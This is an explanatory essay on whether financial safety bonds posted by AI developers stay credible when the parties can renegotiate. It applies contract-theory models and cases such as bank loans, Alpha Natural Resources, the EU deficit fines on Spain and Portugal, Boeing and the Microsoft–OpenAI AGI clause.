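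As in Hart and Moore's contracts, it is hard to base a bond's payments on facts that only the parties know. The four prices have no direct counterpart in a bond, because a developer and an agency are not trading an item.

Suppose the developer promises to obtain an evaluation and to make a serious effort to fix whatever the evaluator finds. The agency knows whether the developer has made that effort, perhaps from talking to its engineers, but could not prove it to a court. The payment can then depend only on what the two parties say. If they agree that the developer complied, the developer pays nothing, and if they agree that it did not, it pays F. If the developer says it complied and the agency says it did not, the developer pays some amount x.

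If the developer complied, the agency must not profit from a false accusation, so x can be no more than zero. If the developer breached, it must not save money by denying the breach, so x must be at least F. Both conditions can hold only if F is zero or less, which means there is no penalty. This result directly applies Maskin and Moore's conditions for two parties to a case where only money changes hands and the breach does not alter how the parties would bargain.

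Destroying value in a dispute can make honesty stable, but not if the parties can call off the destruction. Let F be $100 million, and suppose a dispute destroys the whole bond and also costs the agency $5 million. If the destruction were certain, a false accusation would hurt the agency and a false denial would save the developer nothing. Honesty would then be stable, although both could still tell the same lie. But once a dispute began, they could save $105 million by calling off the destruction. If they split the saving equally, the developer would pay the agency $47.5 million. The agency would therefore profit from accusing a developer that had complied, so the developer would pay whether or not it had breached, and would gain nothing by making the effort to comply.

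The damage here comes from bargaining after both sides have made their reports. This fits a 2007 result by Watson, which Göller's *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* summarises. Parties can achieve the most when they cannot renegotiate, less when they can renegotiate before making their reports, and least when they can renegotiate afterwards.

None of this applies to the central promise in the invented bond, because the bank can check the dates of the launch and the report. Maskin and Moore remark that if a court could verify the relevant facts, the problem would be trivial, since the contract could prescribe the right outcome for each set of facts. The agency would not need the developer to confess, and a false accusation would fail.

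Even when a breach is proven, the parties can still waive the penalty. As in the earlier model, a waiver weakens the bond only if the developer ends up paying less.

Even a wasteful penalty can deter a breach if the developer has to pay to avoid it. Suppose a proven breach obliges the developer to withdraw its model for a year, which would cost it $300 million and would be worth $50 million to the agency. Both would be better off agreeing on a payment instead. With equal bargaining strength, the developer would pay $175 million, far more than the $60 million it gained by launching early. If the developer kept four-fifths of the gain from the deal, it would pay $100 million. If the agency also placed no value on the withdrawal, the payment would fall to $60 million and the developer would break even. Adding a harsher punishment to a bond therefore helps only to the extent that the obligee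 can charge for waiving it. This calculation assumes that the two sides always reach a deal. Maskin and Moore note that failed or inefficient bargaining would make punishments more effective, and Dewatripont's work on private information is relevant to when bargaining fails.

The parties can make more of a commitment enforceable by rewriting it around facts that a bank or a court can check, but the rewritten commitment may be a poor substitute. The bank in the invented bond cannot tell whether the developer gave the evaluator enough access to find anything, and a developer that wanted to save money would cut back on that access.

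## What did Dewatripont show, and when does private information protect a penalty?

In Hart and Moore's model, the buyer and the seller know everything about their deal, but the court does not. A safety agency is unlikely to know a developer that well. It may not know what a six-week delay would cost the developer, or how hard the developer worked on the evaluator's findings. The economist Mathias Dewatripont found that this kind of ignorance can stop two parties from bargaining a penalty away.

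*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) studies a company that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract promises high severance pay, which makes layoffs so expensive that the company would keep its output high even if the competitor entered. A competitor that expects this may stay out.

Dewatripont's model is the closest of the classic models to a safety bond, because the contract is meant to influence someone who has not signed it. A developer might post a bond to persuade customers to rely on its AI models, or to persuade a competitor that it can safely wait for its own evaluations. Once the competitor has waited, the developer and the obligee may both prefer to drop the commitment. The company and its workers in Dewatripont's model are in the same position after a competitor has entered the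 market. High output now only hurts the company, and the workers would accept a modest payment to let the company produce less.

Dewatripont finds that the contract deters nobody if the workers know as much as the company does, because the competitor knows they would rewrite it as soon as it entered. But if one side has private information, the promise of high output can survive renegotiation.

### Why the workers refuse a discount

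Gerratana and Koçkesen's seminar slides, *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, analyze a similar game. A competitor gets nothing if it stays out. If it enters, it gains 2 when the company cuts its output and loses 1 otherwise. The company has either low or high costs, and only the company knows which. After entry, the company would like to cut output in either case, but it gains more by doing so if its costs are high.

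Suppose, using invented figures, that cutting output is worth $10 million to a low-cost company and $60 million to a high-cost one, and that the contract makes the company pay the workers $50 million if output falls. The low-cost company keeps producing, while the high-cost company cuts output and pays the $50 million.

Now suppose a low-cost company asks the workers to accept $8 million instead. They would otherwise get nothing from this company, but they cannot tell it apart from a high-cost company, which would make the same request and would otherwise have paid them $50 million. A low-cost company will never pay more than $10 million. If three companies in four have low costs, accepting even that much would give the workers a three-in-four chance of gaining $10 million and a one-in-four chance of losing $40 million. They would lose $2.5 million on average, so they refuse.

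The competitor therefore expects a low-cost company to keep its output high and a high-cost company to reduce it. Entering would earn the competitor −1 against a low-cost company and 2 against a high-cost one, so it stays out if the chance of low costs is above two-thirds, as it is here.

Suppose the contract set the severance at $80 million. No company would cut its output at that price, so the workers would expect to receive nothing. They would accept $8 million instead from any company that offered it, every company would cut its output, and the competitor would enter. The larger penalty fails because no company would pay it. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that a credible commitment has to tolerate some lapses, particularly by those who would gain most from them. Their example is a government that promises low inflation and would gain most from breaking that promise when unemployment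 is high.

The workers' refusal also depends on what they infer from the request. If nine companies in ten had low costs, a price just under $10 million would benefit the workers on average, and they would refuse it only if they took the request as a sign of high costs. Gerratana and Koçkesen's definition of a renegotiation-proof contract allows workers to draw that inference, but more trusting workers might accept. The competitor must also be able to see the contract. If it cannot, entry becomes a possible outcome even when low costs are very likely. The published paper, *Commitment without reputation* (2015), extends the analysis to a wide class of games.

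Fulghieri and Nagarajan's *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) found the same pattern in loans. A company can borrow heavily to commit itself to competing aggressively. Renegotiation with the lender may undermine this commitment when both sides have the same information, but generally not when one side knows more.

### A bond that some developers would forfeit

The company in these models asks for new terms before it cuts output, so the nearest equivalent for a safety bond is an amendment before a breach. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in August the developer asks the agency for permission to launch without the evaluator's report. Waiting for the report would cost half of all developers $60 million and the other half $150 million, and the agency cannot tell which kind this developer is. The agency keeps any forfeited money, and it values the evaluation at $30 million.

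With a $100 million bond, if the agency refuses permission, a developer with the lower cost will wait, while one with the higher cost will launch and forfeit the bond. The lower-cost developer would pay at most $60 million for permission. If the agency sold permission at that price, it would gain $30 million from each lower-cost developer, after subtracting the value of the lost evaluation, and lose $40 million on each higher-cost developer, which would otherwise have forfeited $100 million. The two types are equally common, so the agency does better to refuse, and the bond deters half of the developers while the rest pay in full.

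Doubling the bond to $200 million removes the deterrent. No developer would launch without permission at that size, so the agency expects no forfeitures. If a developer offers $31 million for permission, the agency gains $1 million by accepting, whichever kind of developer it faces. Every developer therefore makes this offer and launches.

This conclusion assumes that the developer can make a final offer. An agency that could set the price itself might ask for $150 million. Only developers with the higher cost would pay that, and the others would still wait. Even so, the example shows the risk of setting a bond so high that nobody believes the agency would collect it.

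The protection also disappears if the forfeited money goes to the treasury and the agency does not value it. The workers refuse a discount because they might be giving up $50 million of their own. The agency loses nothing it values by selling permission at a discount to a developer that would have forfeited the whole bond, so its ignorance gives it no reason to refuse.

This kind of ignorance doesn't protect the penalty after the breach either. By October the developer has launched, so what waiting would have cost no longer affects how much it will pay to avoid the forfeiture. That amount now depends on how badly the forfeiture would hurt the developer and how strong the evidence against it is. If the agency is uncertain about these, bargaining may still fail, as it sometimes does in Daughety and Reinganum's model of punitive damages.

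### How a contract gives the secret away

Private information may not stay private for the life of a contract. In *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (1989), Dewatripont studied employment contracts in which only the company knows how profitable it is. The company's actions under the contract gradually reveal its profitability, which creates new opportunities for both sides to gain by rewriting the terms.

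Dewatripont and Maskin illustrate the problem with a company that buys insurance against a bad market. Only the company will know whether the market is good or bad, but the insurer can see how many people the company employs in each of two periods. The contract therefore pays out only if the company employs fewer people than would be efficient even in a bad market. A company in a good market would lose too much by shrinking that far, so it does not make a false claim. Like a penalty, the excessive job cuts waste value to keep the company honest.

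After the first period, however, the insurer has seen the cuts and knows that the market is bad. The cuts planned for the second period are no longer needed as proof, so both sides gain by cancelling them. A company in a good market foresees that it could collect the insurance by making excessive cuts for one period instead of two, which may make a false claim worthwhile.

One remedy is to leave the second-period cuts out of the contract from the start, so that only the first-period cuts discourage false claims. Another is to require the same first-period employment in every market, so that the insurer learns nothing until the second period. Dewatripont and Maskin also consider a mixture, in which a company in a good market sometimes behaves during the first period as if the market were bad, so the insurer can't be sure that job cuts mean a bad market.

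To see how this deters renegotiation, suppose that one more worker in the second period would cost $100,000 in wages and produce $120,000 in a bad market or $200,000 in a good one. Restoring the job in a bad market creates $20,000 of value. But it also makes the bad-market terms more tempting to a company that is really in a good market, and the insurer would have to pay such a company $80,000 more to keep it from choosing them. If the two markets are equally likely, the insurer leaves the contract alone as long as a company in a good market pretends at least a quarter of the time. (The figures are invented, but the calculation follows Dewatripont and Maskin's condition.)

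Some pretending of this kind is worth arranging if, in the second period, each additional worker is not much less productive than the one before. The second-period cuts then waste little value relative to how much they discourage false claims. The best contract that survives renegotiation therefore tends to reveal information more slowly than the parties would choose if they could commit not to renegotiate.

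The example assumes that the insurer, which knows less, makes the proposals. Dewatripont and Maskin report that the results also hold when the company makes them, if there are two periods and one chance to renegotiate. With three or more periods, a contract that withstands the company's proposals in the same strong sense may not exist.

A safety bond with regular progress reports could have the same problem. If the agency learned in June that the evaluation was late for innocent reasons, it would find it harder to insist on the September deadline. A developer that expected this might make less effort to start the evaluation on time.

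### Renegotiating before anyone knows the outcome

Some safety bonds might depend on outcomes instead of conduct. For example, a developer could forfeit its bond if criminals used its model in a major cyberattack within three years. Most of its safety work would be over long before anyone knew the outcome, so the parties would have plenty of time to renegotiate.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) analysed this interval in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, a working paper that became a standard article in 1990. In their model, an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries, so it pays more after a good outcome than after a bad one. The worker dislikes risk, but the employer does not mind it.

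Suppose hard work brings a 75 per cent chance of a good outcome and shirking a 25 per cent chance. The worker would accept a guaranteed $64,000 if allowed to shirk, but would need a guaranteed $100,000 to work hard. If the worker has logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about attitudes to risk, the cheapest contract that makes hard work worthwhile pays $125,000 after a good outcome and $51,200 after a bad one. It costs the employer $106,550 on average.

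Once the work is done, the risk serves no purpose. The worker would be as happy with a guaranteed $100,000, so the employer could offer slightly more than that and save about $6,500. But a worker who expects this offer will shirk, because the pay will be the same with or without hard work. Fudenberg and Tirole prove that when the parties can renegotiate, no contract can ensure that the worker works hard.

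They find that the contract can survive only if the worker sometimes shirks. With logarithmic utility, their formula for the highest possible probability of hard work, x, becomes:

x / (1 − x) = s(h − l) / [h(1 − h)(g − b)]

Here s is the certain pay of a worker who shirks, h and l are the chances of a good outcome with and without hard work, and g and b are the payments after good and bad outcomes. In the example the right-hand side is about 2.3, which makes x about 70 per cent. If workers shirk 30 per cent of the time, the employer cannot offer hard workers a safer deal without also attracting the shirkers, and overpaying the shirkers would cost more than the safer deal saved.

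Fudenberg and Tirole show that the same mixture arises without anyone choosing their effort at random. If workers differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and the employer does not know who is who, each worker makes a definite choice and some of them shirk.

An agency holding an outcome-based bond might likewise agree to release it early for a fixed fee if it were sure that the developer had been careful. It would refuse only if it suspected that some developers had neglected their safety work, and that suspicion would last only if some of them had, so protecting the penalty this way means accepting some loss of safety.

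The cost depends on the developer's attitude to risk. If the developer were indifferent to risk, a fixed fee would have no advantage over the bond, and x could reach 100 per cent. A company with billions in cash might be nearly indifferent to the risk of losing a $100 million bond, but a start-up would not be.

### A coin toss that punishes the offer

Three economists, including one at the Toulouse School of Economics, have proposed a way to restore full effort in this model without any shirking. They first circulated it as *Mediated Renegotiation* (2025). In the version that replaced it, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, the employer and the worker sign the original contract with an extra clause, which works as follows:

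1. After the worker has chosen how hard to work, the employer may propose new terms.
2. Before answering, the worker may secretly report the proposal to a computer program. The program tosses a fair coin and shows the result only to the worker.
3. After a report, the original contract becomes more generous if the coin lands one way and less generous if it lands the other.
4. The worker then accepts or rejects the employer's proposal.
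5. If the original contract stays in force, the program publishes the report and the coin toss, so that a court can check the payment. If the worker accepts the new terms, both stay secret.

In the numerical example, the coin could double or halve both payments. A worker with logarithmic utility is indifferent between this gamble and the original contract, so has no reason to report a proposal the employer has not made.

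Suppose the employer offers to replace the contract with a guaranteed $100,000, and the worker reports the proposal. If the payments halve, the original contract is worth the same to the worker as a guaranteed $50,000, so the worker accepts the offer. If they double, it is worth the same as a guaranteed $200,000, so the worker rejects the offer. The employer pays $100,000 half of the time and an average of $213,100 the other half, or about $156,550 overall. Even the lowest offer the worker would ever accept, just over $50,000, costs the employer about $131,550 on average, compared with $106,550 for leaving the contract alone. The employer therefore makes no proposal. The worker expects none, so can work hard every time. Attar and colleagues show that a small change to the payments makes hard work strictly better for the worker than shirking.

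The report and the coin toss must be hidden from the employer, which could otherwise tailor its proposal to them and avoid the punishment. The employer must also need the worker's consent to change the terms, and the new terms must replace the old ones completely. If the employer could add a second contract, it could promise a bonus that is paid only if the original contract pays its standard amounts. The worker would then keep quiet and take the bonus. Attar and colleagues say that a modified version prevents this by paying a fixed amount after a bad outcome, so that the payment does not reveal the worker's report.

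They suggest running the clause as a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain, to avoid needing a trusted third party. Existing smart contracts cannot easily show a coin toss to only one person, so in this version everyone can see the coin. The worker instead submits a sealed message that either keeps the original terms or bets on one side of the coin. Nobody else can read the message until the worker reveals it, and the worker cannot change it after submitting it. The paper includes sample code.

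This would be difficult to use in an AI safety bond. The worker can turn down new terms, but an agency can waive a forfeiture without the developer's agreement, and a developer that owes $100 million is unlikely to object. To make the developer turn down forgiveness half the time, the original contract would have to offer it something better than forgiveness, which could only be a payment from the agency. The agency would therefore have to risk public money on a 50-50 chance to make its own threat credible.

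The clause is better suited to an outcome-based bond before the outcome is known, if the agency needs the developer's consent to exchange the bond for a fixed fee. In practice, the developer would probably request the exchange. Attar and colleagues say their method also works when the worker proposes the new terms, but the employer must then send the secret report.

### What should the obligee not know?

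Dewatripont and Maskin argue that parties who expect to renegotiate may choose not to monitor some things. A safety agency that knows less about the developer may be harder to bargain with, but it will probably also miss more breaches. If its detection rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the effective penalty would have to rise by 80 per cent to keep the expected penalty the same.

In their insurance example, hiding the company's employment in the first period can help, because its early behaviour then reveals nothing about the market, but hiding it in the second period doesn't, because the company would employ as many people as suited it. For a safety bond, this suggests that the agency should monitor the conduct that triggers the forfeiture and avoid learning why the developer wants relief. In the invented bond, the agency can enforce the deadline without seeing the developer's sales forecasts.

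The developer may want to show the agency its books anyway. In the August example, a developer that would lose only $60 million by waiting would like the agency to know this, because the agency could then sell it permission without fear of giving up a $100 million forfeiture. If developers in this position can prove what waiting would cost them, they will, and the agency's ignorance will no longer protect the bond. The agency could refuse to look at the books, but it might then miss evidence that the developer had cut its safety budget.

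## How often do enforcers waive penalties in practice?

Enforcers have waived penalties on coal companies, governments and an aircraft manufacturer. It is much harder to find out whether companies behave worse because they expect leniency, since a researcher would need to know how the same companies would have behaved under a stricter enforcer. Famous cases can't show how often enforcers waive penalties, because they often became famous when the enforcer backed down. The best evidence on the rate comes from bank lending, where researchers have followed a large sample of contracts over several years.

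### Bank loans

Companies listed on American stock markets must report their important debts to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, used these filings to follow 1,000 loan agreements that such companies signed between 1996 and 2005. The average agreement was for $450 million over 3.3 years. They recorded the first time the borrower and its lenders changed the amount, the interest rate or the repayment date. They ignored changes that the contract itself prescribed, such as a higher interest rate after the borrower's credit rating fell.

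The parties renegotiated 645 of the loans, and 208 ran to their original end date. The other 147 were still running when the study ended, or the borrower had stopped filing reports. Leaving those aside, the parties renegotiated about three-quarters of the loans, and nearly all of the long ones:

| Original length of loan | Number of loans | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 194 | 27% |
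| 1 to 3 years | 172 | 73% |
| 3 to 5 years | 255 | 94% |
| More than 5 years | 232 | 98% |

The first change came after about a year and a half on average and was usually substantial. For example, the typical change in the amount was $193 million. Roberts later found, in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, that the parties to a typical bank loan renegotiate it five times, or about once every nine months.

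However, fewer than 18 per cent of the renegotiations were connected, even indirectly, with a missed payment or a broken covenant. A covenant is a promise about the borrower's finances, such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings, and the lender may demand early repayment if the borrower breaks it. At most about 116 of the 1,000 loans had a renegotiation of this kind, so the figures do not mean that banks forgive nine broken promises out of ten.

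Most of the other changes were responses to new facts. A company that had grown or reduced its debts was more likely to get extra credit or a lower interest rate. Some borrowers wanted to do things the original terms prohibited, such as buying another company. These were amendments without a breach, like moving the evaluator's deadline after a flood, so they give borrowers little reason to break their promises.

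The 18 per cent is not a waiver rate. To calculate one, Roberts and Sufi would have needed to know how many borrowers broke their terms and how many of those the lenders punished. Their study also left out the simplest kind of waiver, because it did not count a renegotiation when a bank excused a broken covenant without changing the loan's amount, interest rate or repayment date.

When a lender excuses a serious breach, the gain is often the difference between the borrower's value as a working business and what its assets would fetch in a forced sale. Roberts and Sufi point out that a struggling borrower may be unable to pay a financial penalty, which leaves liquidation as the only threat. If liquidation would destroy value, the two sides will negotiate to avoid it. The borrower's shareholders are likely to get nothing from enforcement, because they are paid last when a company is broken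 up. The lender gets whatever enforcement brings in.

Since the lender wants the money, it can charge for leniency. Earlier research cited by Roberts and Sufi found that broken covenants often led to higher interest rates and less available credit. Lenders also charge a fee for almost every amendment. A borrower that breaks a covenant therefore pays something, though usually less than the contract allows the lender to take. This matches the earlier formula for the effective penalty, in which an obligee that keeps the money can sell a waiver at a high price.

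The loans offer little support for Schelling's suggestion that a bet with many people would be hard to undo. The average loan had between eight and nine lenders, and a change to the interest rate or repayment date often required all of them to agree, but the number of lenders was barely related to whether the parties renegotiated. These lenders were professionals who expected amendments and had procedures for them, so a bet with several hundred strangers might still be harder to undo.

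Roberts and Sufi also found that automatic terms can strengthen the lender's position. About 73 per cent of the contracts had a pricing grid, a schedule that raises or lowers the interest rate as the borrower's finances change. When a borrower's cash flow fell, a grid based on cash flow made the parties more likely to agree on less credit and a higher rate. A borrower in decline would otherwise be happy to keep its old terms, but the grid raises its costs automatically, so it has to ask the lender for relief. Forfeiture by default would put a developer under similar pressure.

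### Wyoming and Alpha Natural Resources

Some American states have let large coal companies self-bond, which means the company promises to pay for restoring its land but sets aside no cash or collateral. Alpha Natural Resources had about $676 million of these promises outstanding, mostly in Wyoming and West Virginia, according to Insurance Journal's *Alpha Natural Resources Reaches Deal with U.S. to Exit Bankruptcy, Clean-Up Mines* (2016).

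In 2015 Wyoming's environmental regulator told Alpha to post a bond to cover the clean-up of its mines in the state, which would cost up to $411 million. Alpha had not done so when it filed for bankruptcy in August. Wyoming Public Media's *WY & Alpha Reach Agreement On Clean-Up Debt* (2015) reported that a month later the state accepted a "super priority" claim for $61 million, about 15 per cent of the total, which would be paid before other creditors' claims. Its claim to the remaining $350 million had a lower priority. If that claim had paid ten cents on the dollar (an invented figure), the state would have collected $96 million in all.

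In return, the state agreed not to revoke Alpha's mining permits or demand more financial backing for its two Wyoming mines, according to Coal Age's *Alpha Works With Wyoming Regulators on Self-Bonding Deal*. The waiver kept the mines open and let Alpha keep selling coal, which was probably its best hope of paying for any clean-up. The governor explained the deal by emphasising that Alpha could stay in business and keep its employees, in a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Governor Mead Announces Agreement Protecting Wyoming in Alpha Bankruptcy*.

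The regulator had almost nothing to gain from enforcement. Alpha could not produce $411 million, and any money it did produce would have gone to restoring land, not to the regulator's budget. Taxpayers bore much of the risk of leniency because they might have had to pay for any restoration Alpha left undone.

Wyoming's concession did not last. WQBE's *Alpha Natural Resources Bankruptcy Plan Hits a Snag* reported that federal regulators found the state had failed to require adequate bonding. The US Department of the Interior then threatened to block the transfer of federal mining leases unless Alpha replaced its self-bonds, according to the Casper Star Tribune's *Contura acquires Wyoming assets after Alpha's bankruptcy emergence*. In July 2016, the bankruptcy court approved a new plan that transferred the Wyoming mines to Contura Energy, a company backed by Alpha's senior lenders. Secured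 financing would replace all $411 million of the self-bonds, according to the Wyoming Mining Association's *Bankruptcy court approves Alpha Natural Resources bankruptcy plan, ends self-bonding*.

The federal government could reverse Wyoming's concession because it controlled leases that the company needed. Wyoming was not necessarily careless, since in September 2015 it was dealing with a company that had just gone bankrupt and might have closed its mines, whereas the July 2016 plan involved well-funded new owners. West Virginia also settled with Alpha, for more than $300 million. The company's secured creditors helped to pay for the settlement, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *DEP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Alpha Natural Resources*. Creditors who wanted the business to survive could apparently offer more than Alpha alone.

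Wyoming's more serious mistake was to accept Alpha's promise as security instead of holding money. In the invented safety bond, a bank already holds the developer's $100 million, so the agency could collect it even if the developer went bankrupt, provided the escrow agreement kept the money out of reach of other creditors. Two other bankrupt coal companies, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, also relied on self-bonds, and WQBE reported that the three companies had $2.3 billion of them across five states.

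### The deficit fines on Spain and Portugal

European Union rules require governments to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national output. On 12 July 2016 the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote, decided that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to meet this limit. It added that Spain had relaxed its fiscal stance in 2015 (Council of the European Union, 2016).

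The European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) explains that this decision legally obliged the Commission, the EU's executive, to propose fines of up to 0.2 per cent of each country's output. But the rules also allowed the Commission to recommend cancelling the fines, and it did so on 27 July after both governments asked it to. The Council agreed on 8 August, less than four weeks after finding the two countries in breach. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), officially a decision "on imposing a fine", set Portugal's fine at zero.

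Fining Spain and Portugal would have increased the deficits the fines were supposed to reduce, and angered two governments whose cooperation the others needed. The ministers who voted would have received nothing for their national budgets, because EU law assigns such fines to the euro area's rescue fund. Some may also have been thinking of their own future deficits. Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* reported that Peter Kazimír, who was chairing the ministers' meetings, saw no appetite among member states for reversing the Commission's proposals.

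Economic conditions partly justified the waiver. Spain pointed to its reforms during a difficult period, which could reasonably count in a government's favour. But the Commission did not accept that exceptional economic circumstances justified reducing Spain's fine, so the waiver was more than an adjustment to an unexpected shock.

Both countries also received new deadlines for bringing their deficits below the limit, the end of 2016 for Portugal and the end of 2018 for Spain. The rules also required the Commission to propose suspending some EU development funding, but it postponed that proposal, according to EUbusiness.

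Spain may have relaxed its budget in 2015 because it did not expect to pay a fine, but 2015 was also an election year, when governments have other reasons to spend more. One country's budget is not enough evidence to tell these motives apart.

### Boeing's broken agreement

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors charge a company with a crime but put the case on hold. They drop the charge if the company keeps its promises for an agreed period, and can take the company to court if it doesn't. The threat of prosecution works like a bond, which a company would forfeit by misbehaving.

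In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading aviation regulators about flight-control software on its 737 Max. Two of these planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted the facts, and the department agreed to defer prosecution. The department's official case history, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records that in May 2024 it found Boeing in breach of the agreement because the company had failed to set up and enforce an adequate programme for preventing fraud. Prosecutors were then free to pursue the original charge.

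Boeing and the Justice Department first negotiated a guilty plea. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it in December 2024, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department signed a new deal with Boeing and asked him to dismiss the charge.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) set the fine at $487.2 million, which the department described as the legal maximum. Boeing had paid half of this under the 2021 agreement, so it owed another $243.6 million. It also had to pay $444.5 million to the families of the dead, or about $1.28 million for each person killed, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. These three obligations make up the $1.1 billion that news reports usually give as the deal's cost. The $455 million overstates the penalty, because it includes spending since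 July 2024 and Boeing would presumably have spent some of it anyway.

The breach was therefore expensive. The department's main concession was to give up the conviction and the independent monitor. Boeing could instead hire a compliance consultant of its choice.

Waiving the penalty let Boeing avoid a criminal conviction, which can endanger a company's government contracts, and spared the department a trial. Neither the prosecutors nor the families would have received the fine, which goes to the Treasury. A trial would have offered the families a public verdict, but only the settlement guaranteed them compensation.

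The victims' families disagreed about the deal. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported it, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Others objected that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction and would escape independent monitoring. They also feared that the legal time limit would prevent prosecutors from reviving the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement too.

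O'Connor agreed with several of the objections. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the charge. The government also argued that Boeing might dispute the breach, but O'Connor replied that the 2021 agreement let the government alone decide whether Boeing had breached it. He concluded that the new deal did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers.

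The judge dismissed the charge anyway. Under precedent, he could check whether prosecutors had acted in good faith, given adequate reasons and respected the victims' rights, but he could not replace their view of the public interest with his own. An agency holding a safety bond will seldom have better evidence than the signed confession these prosecutors had, or more control over whether to declare a breach. Strong evidence and that control may help an agency enforce a penalty, but they do not make it willing to do so.

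The families appealed, but in March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. The court also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review the dismissal itself. It rejected the families' worry about the time limit, finding that prosecutors could bring the charge again if Boeing broke the new agreement.

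Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late. *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reported that the families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that companies could exploit a "mootness" loophole. The court refused on 22 May 2026 and issued an amended opinion, and its decision took formal effect on 18 June. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* has since reported that the families' lawyers expect the first payments from the $444.5 million fund.

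### Does expecting leniency change behaviour?

The loans, the mines, the deficit fines and the Boeing case don't show whether expecting leniency leads companies or countries to take more risks. Roberts and Sufi measured how often the parties changed their loan contracts, but not whether borrowers took more risks because they expected to renegotiate. Alpha, Spain, Portugal and Boeing had all fallen short before the enforcer gave way, and there was no otherwise identical company or country with a stricter enforcer to compare them with.

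*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), by the economist Judson Boomhower, studies oil and gas producers in Texas. A badly maintained well can contaminate groundwater, and plugging an old one costs money. A small producer could take the profits from its wells and then go bankrupt, leaving the state with the damage. In the early 2000s Texas made this harder by requiring producers to obtain bonds, which they bought from private sureties.

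Using state records, Boomhower found that the requirement drove some small producers out of the industry and that production shifted towards larger companies. The producers that left tended to have worse environmental records. Small producers that stayed reduced their output, and environmental damage among small producers fell substantially.

A surety pays for any default, so it has good reason to charge careless producers more or to turn them away. It decides this before it issues the bond, when there is no breach to forgive and no failing company to save. Wyoming's regulator had to be strict with Alpha when the company was already close to bankruptcy and its employees' jobs were at risk, but a surety in Texas could refuse to take on a risky customer.

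The study measures the effect of bankruptcy, though, not waiver. For a producer deciding how carefully to run a well, the two are similar, since either one lowers the penalty it expects to pay. The results therefore support the claim that companies respond to the expected penalty and not just the written one, but they do not show how much worse a company would behave if, say, the chance of a waiver rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Part of the improvement also came from careless producers leaving rather than from producers taking more care.

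Private sureties do not remove the risk of waiver, because Texas could still decide not to claim on a bond. If it regularly chose not to, sureties would expect to pay out less often, and competition would probably push their prices down, even for careless producers. The bonds would then lose some of their effect.

Hoppe and Schmitz's laboratory experiment provides more direct evidence on renegotiation, and suggests that the prospect of it may do less harm than the models imply. But none of the participants had a regulator that needed their cooperation or employees whose jobs were at stake.

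## Have AI developers' binding terms been rewritten by agreement?

No AI developer has yet had a large safety bond, but developers have rewritten some of their binding agreements with investors, donors and governments. The best documented case is the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which once contained a term that would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The companies removed the term before it took effect.

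### The AGI clause

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders soon concluded that donations would not pay for the research they planned. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in a new for-profit subsidiary, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 court ruling available on FindLaw. Under the deal, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

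The software developer Simon Willison explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that, under this limit, Microsoft's commercial rights would have lapsed once OpenAI achieved AGI. TechRadar describes the clause as a vague trigger that OpenAI alone could pull. In 2023 the companies agreed on a financial test, which the news site The Information reported in December 2024. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test protected Microsoft from OpenAI declaring AGI merely because it had a clever chatbot, but someone would still have had to judge how much a system could earn.

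Microsoft had agreed by January 2023 to invest $13 billion, and the clause could have ended its access to OpenAI's technology just as that technology became most valuable. OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI, but a disputed declaration would have put it in conflict with Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. The clause also suited OpenAI's nonprofit mission, because it kept AGI out of a commercial licence.

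In October 2025 the companies weakened the clause. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft supported the change and received a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel verified one. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, it gained more freedom to develop products with other companies and to release models that anyone can download.

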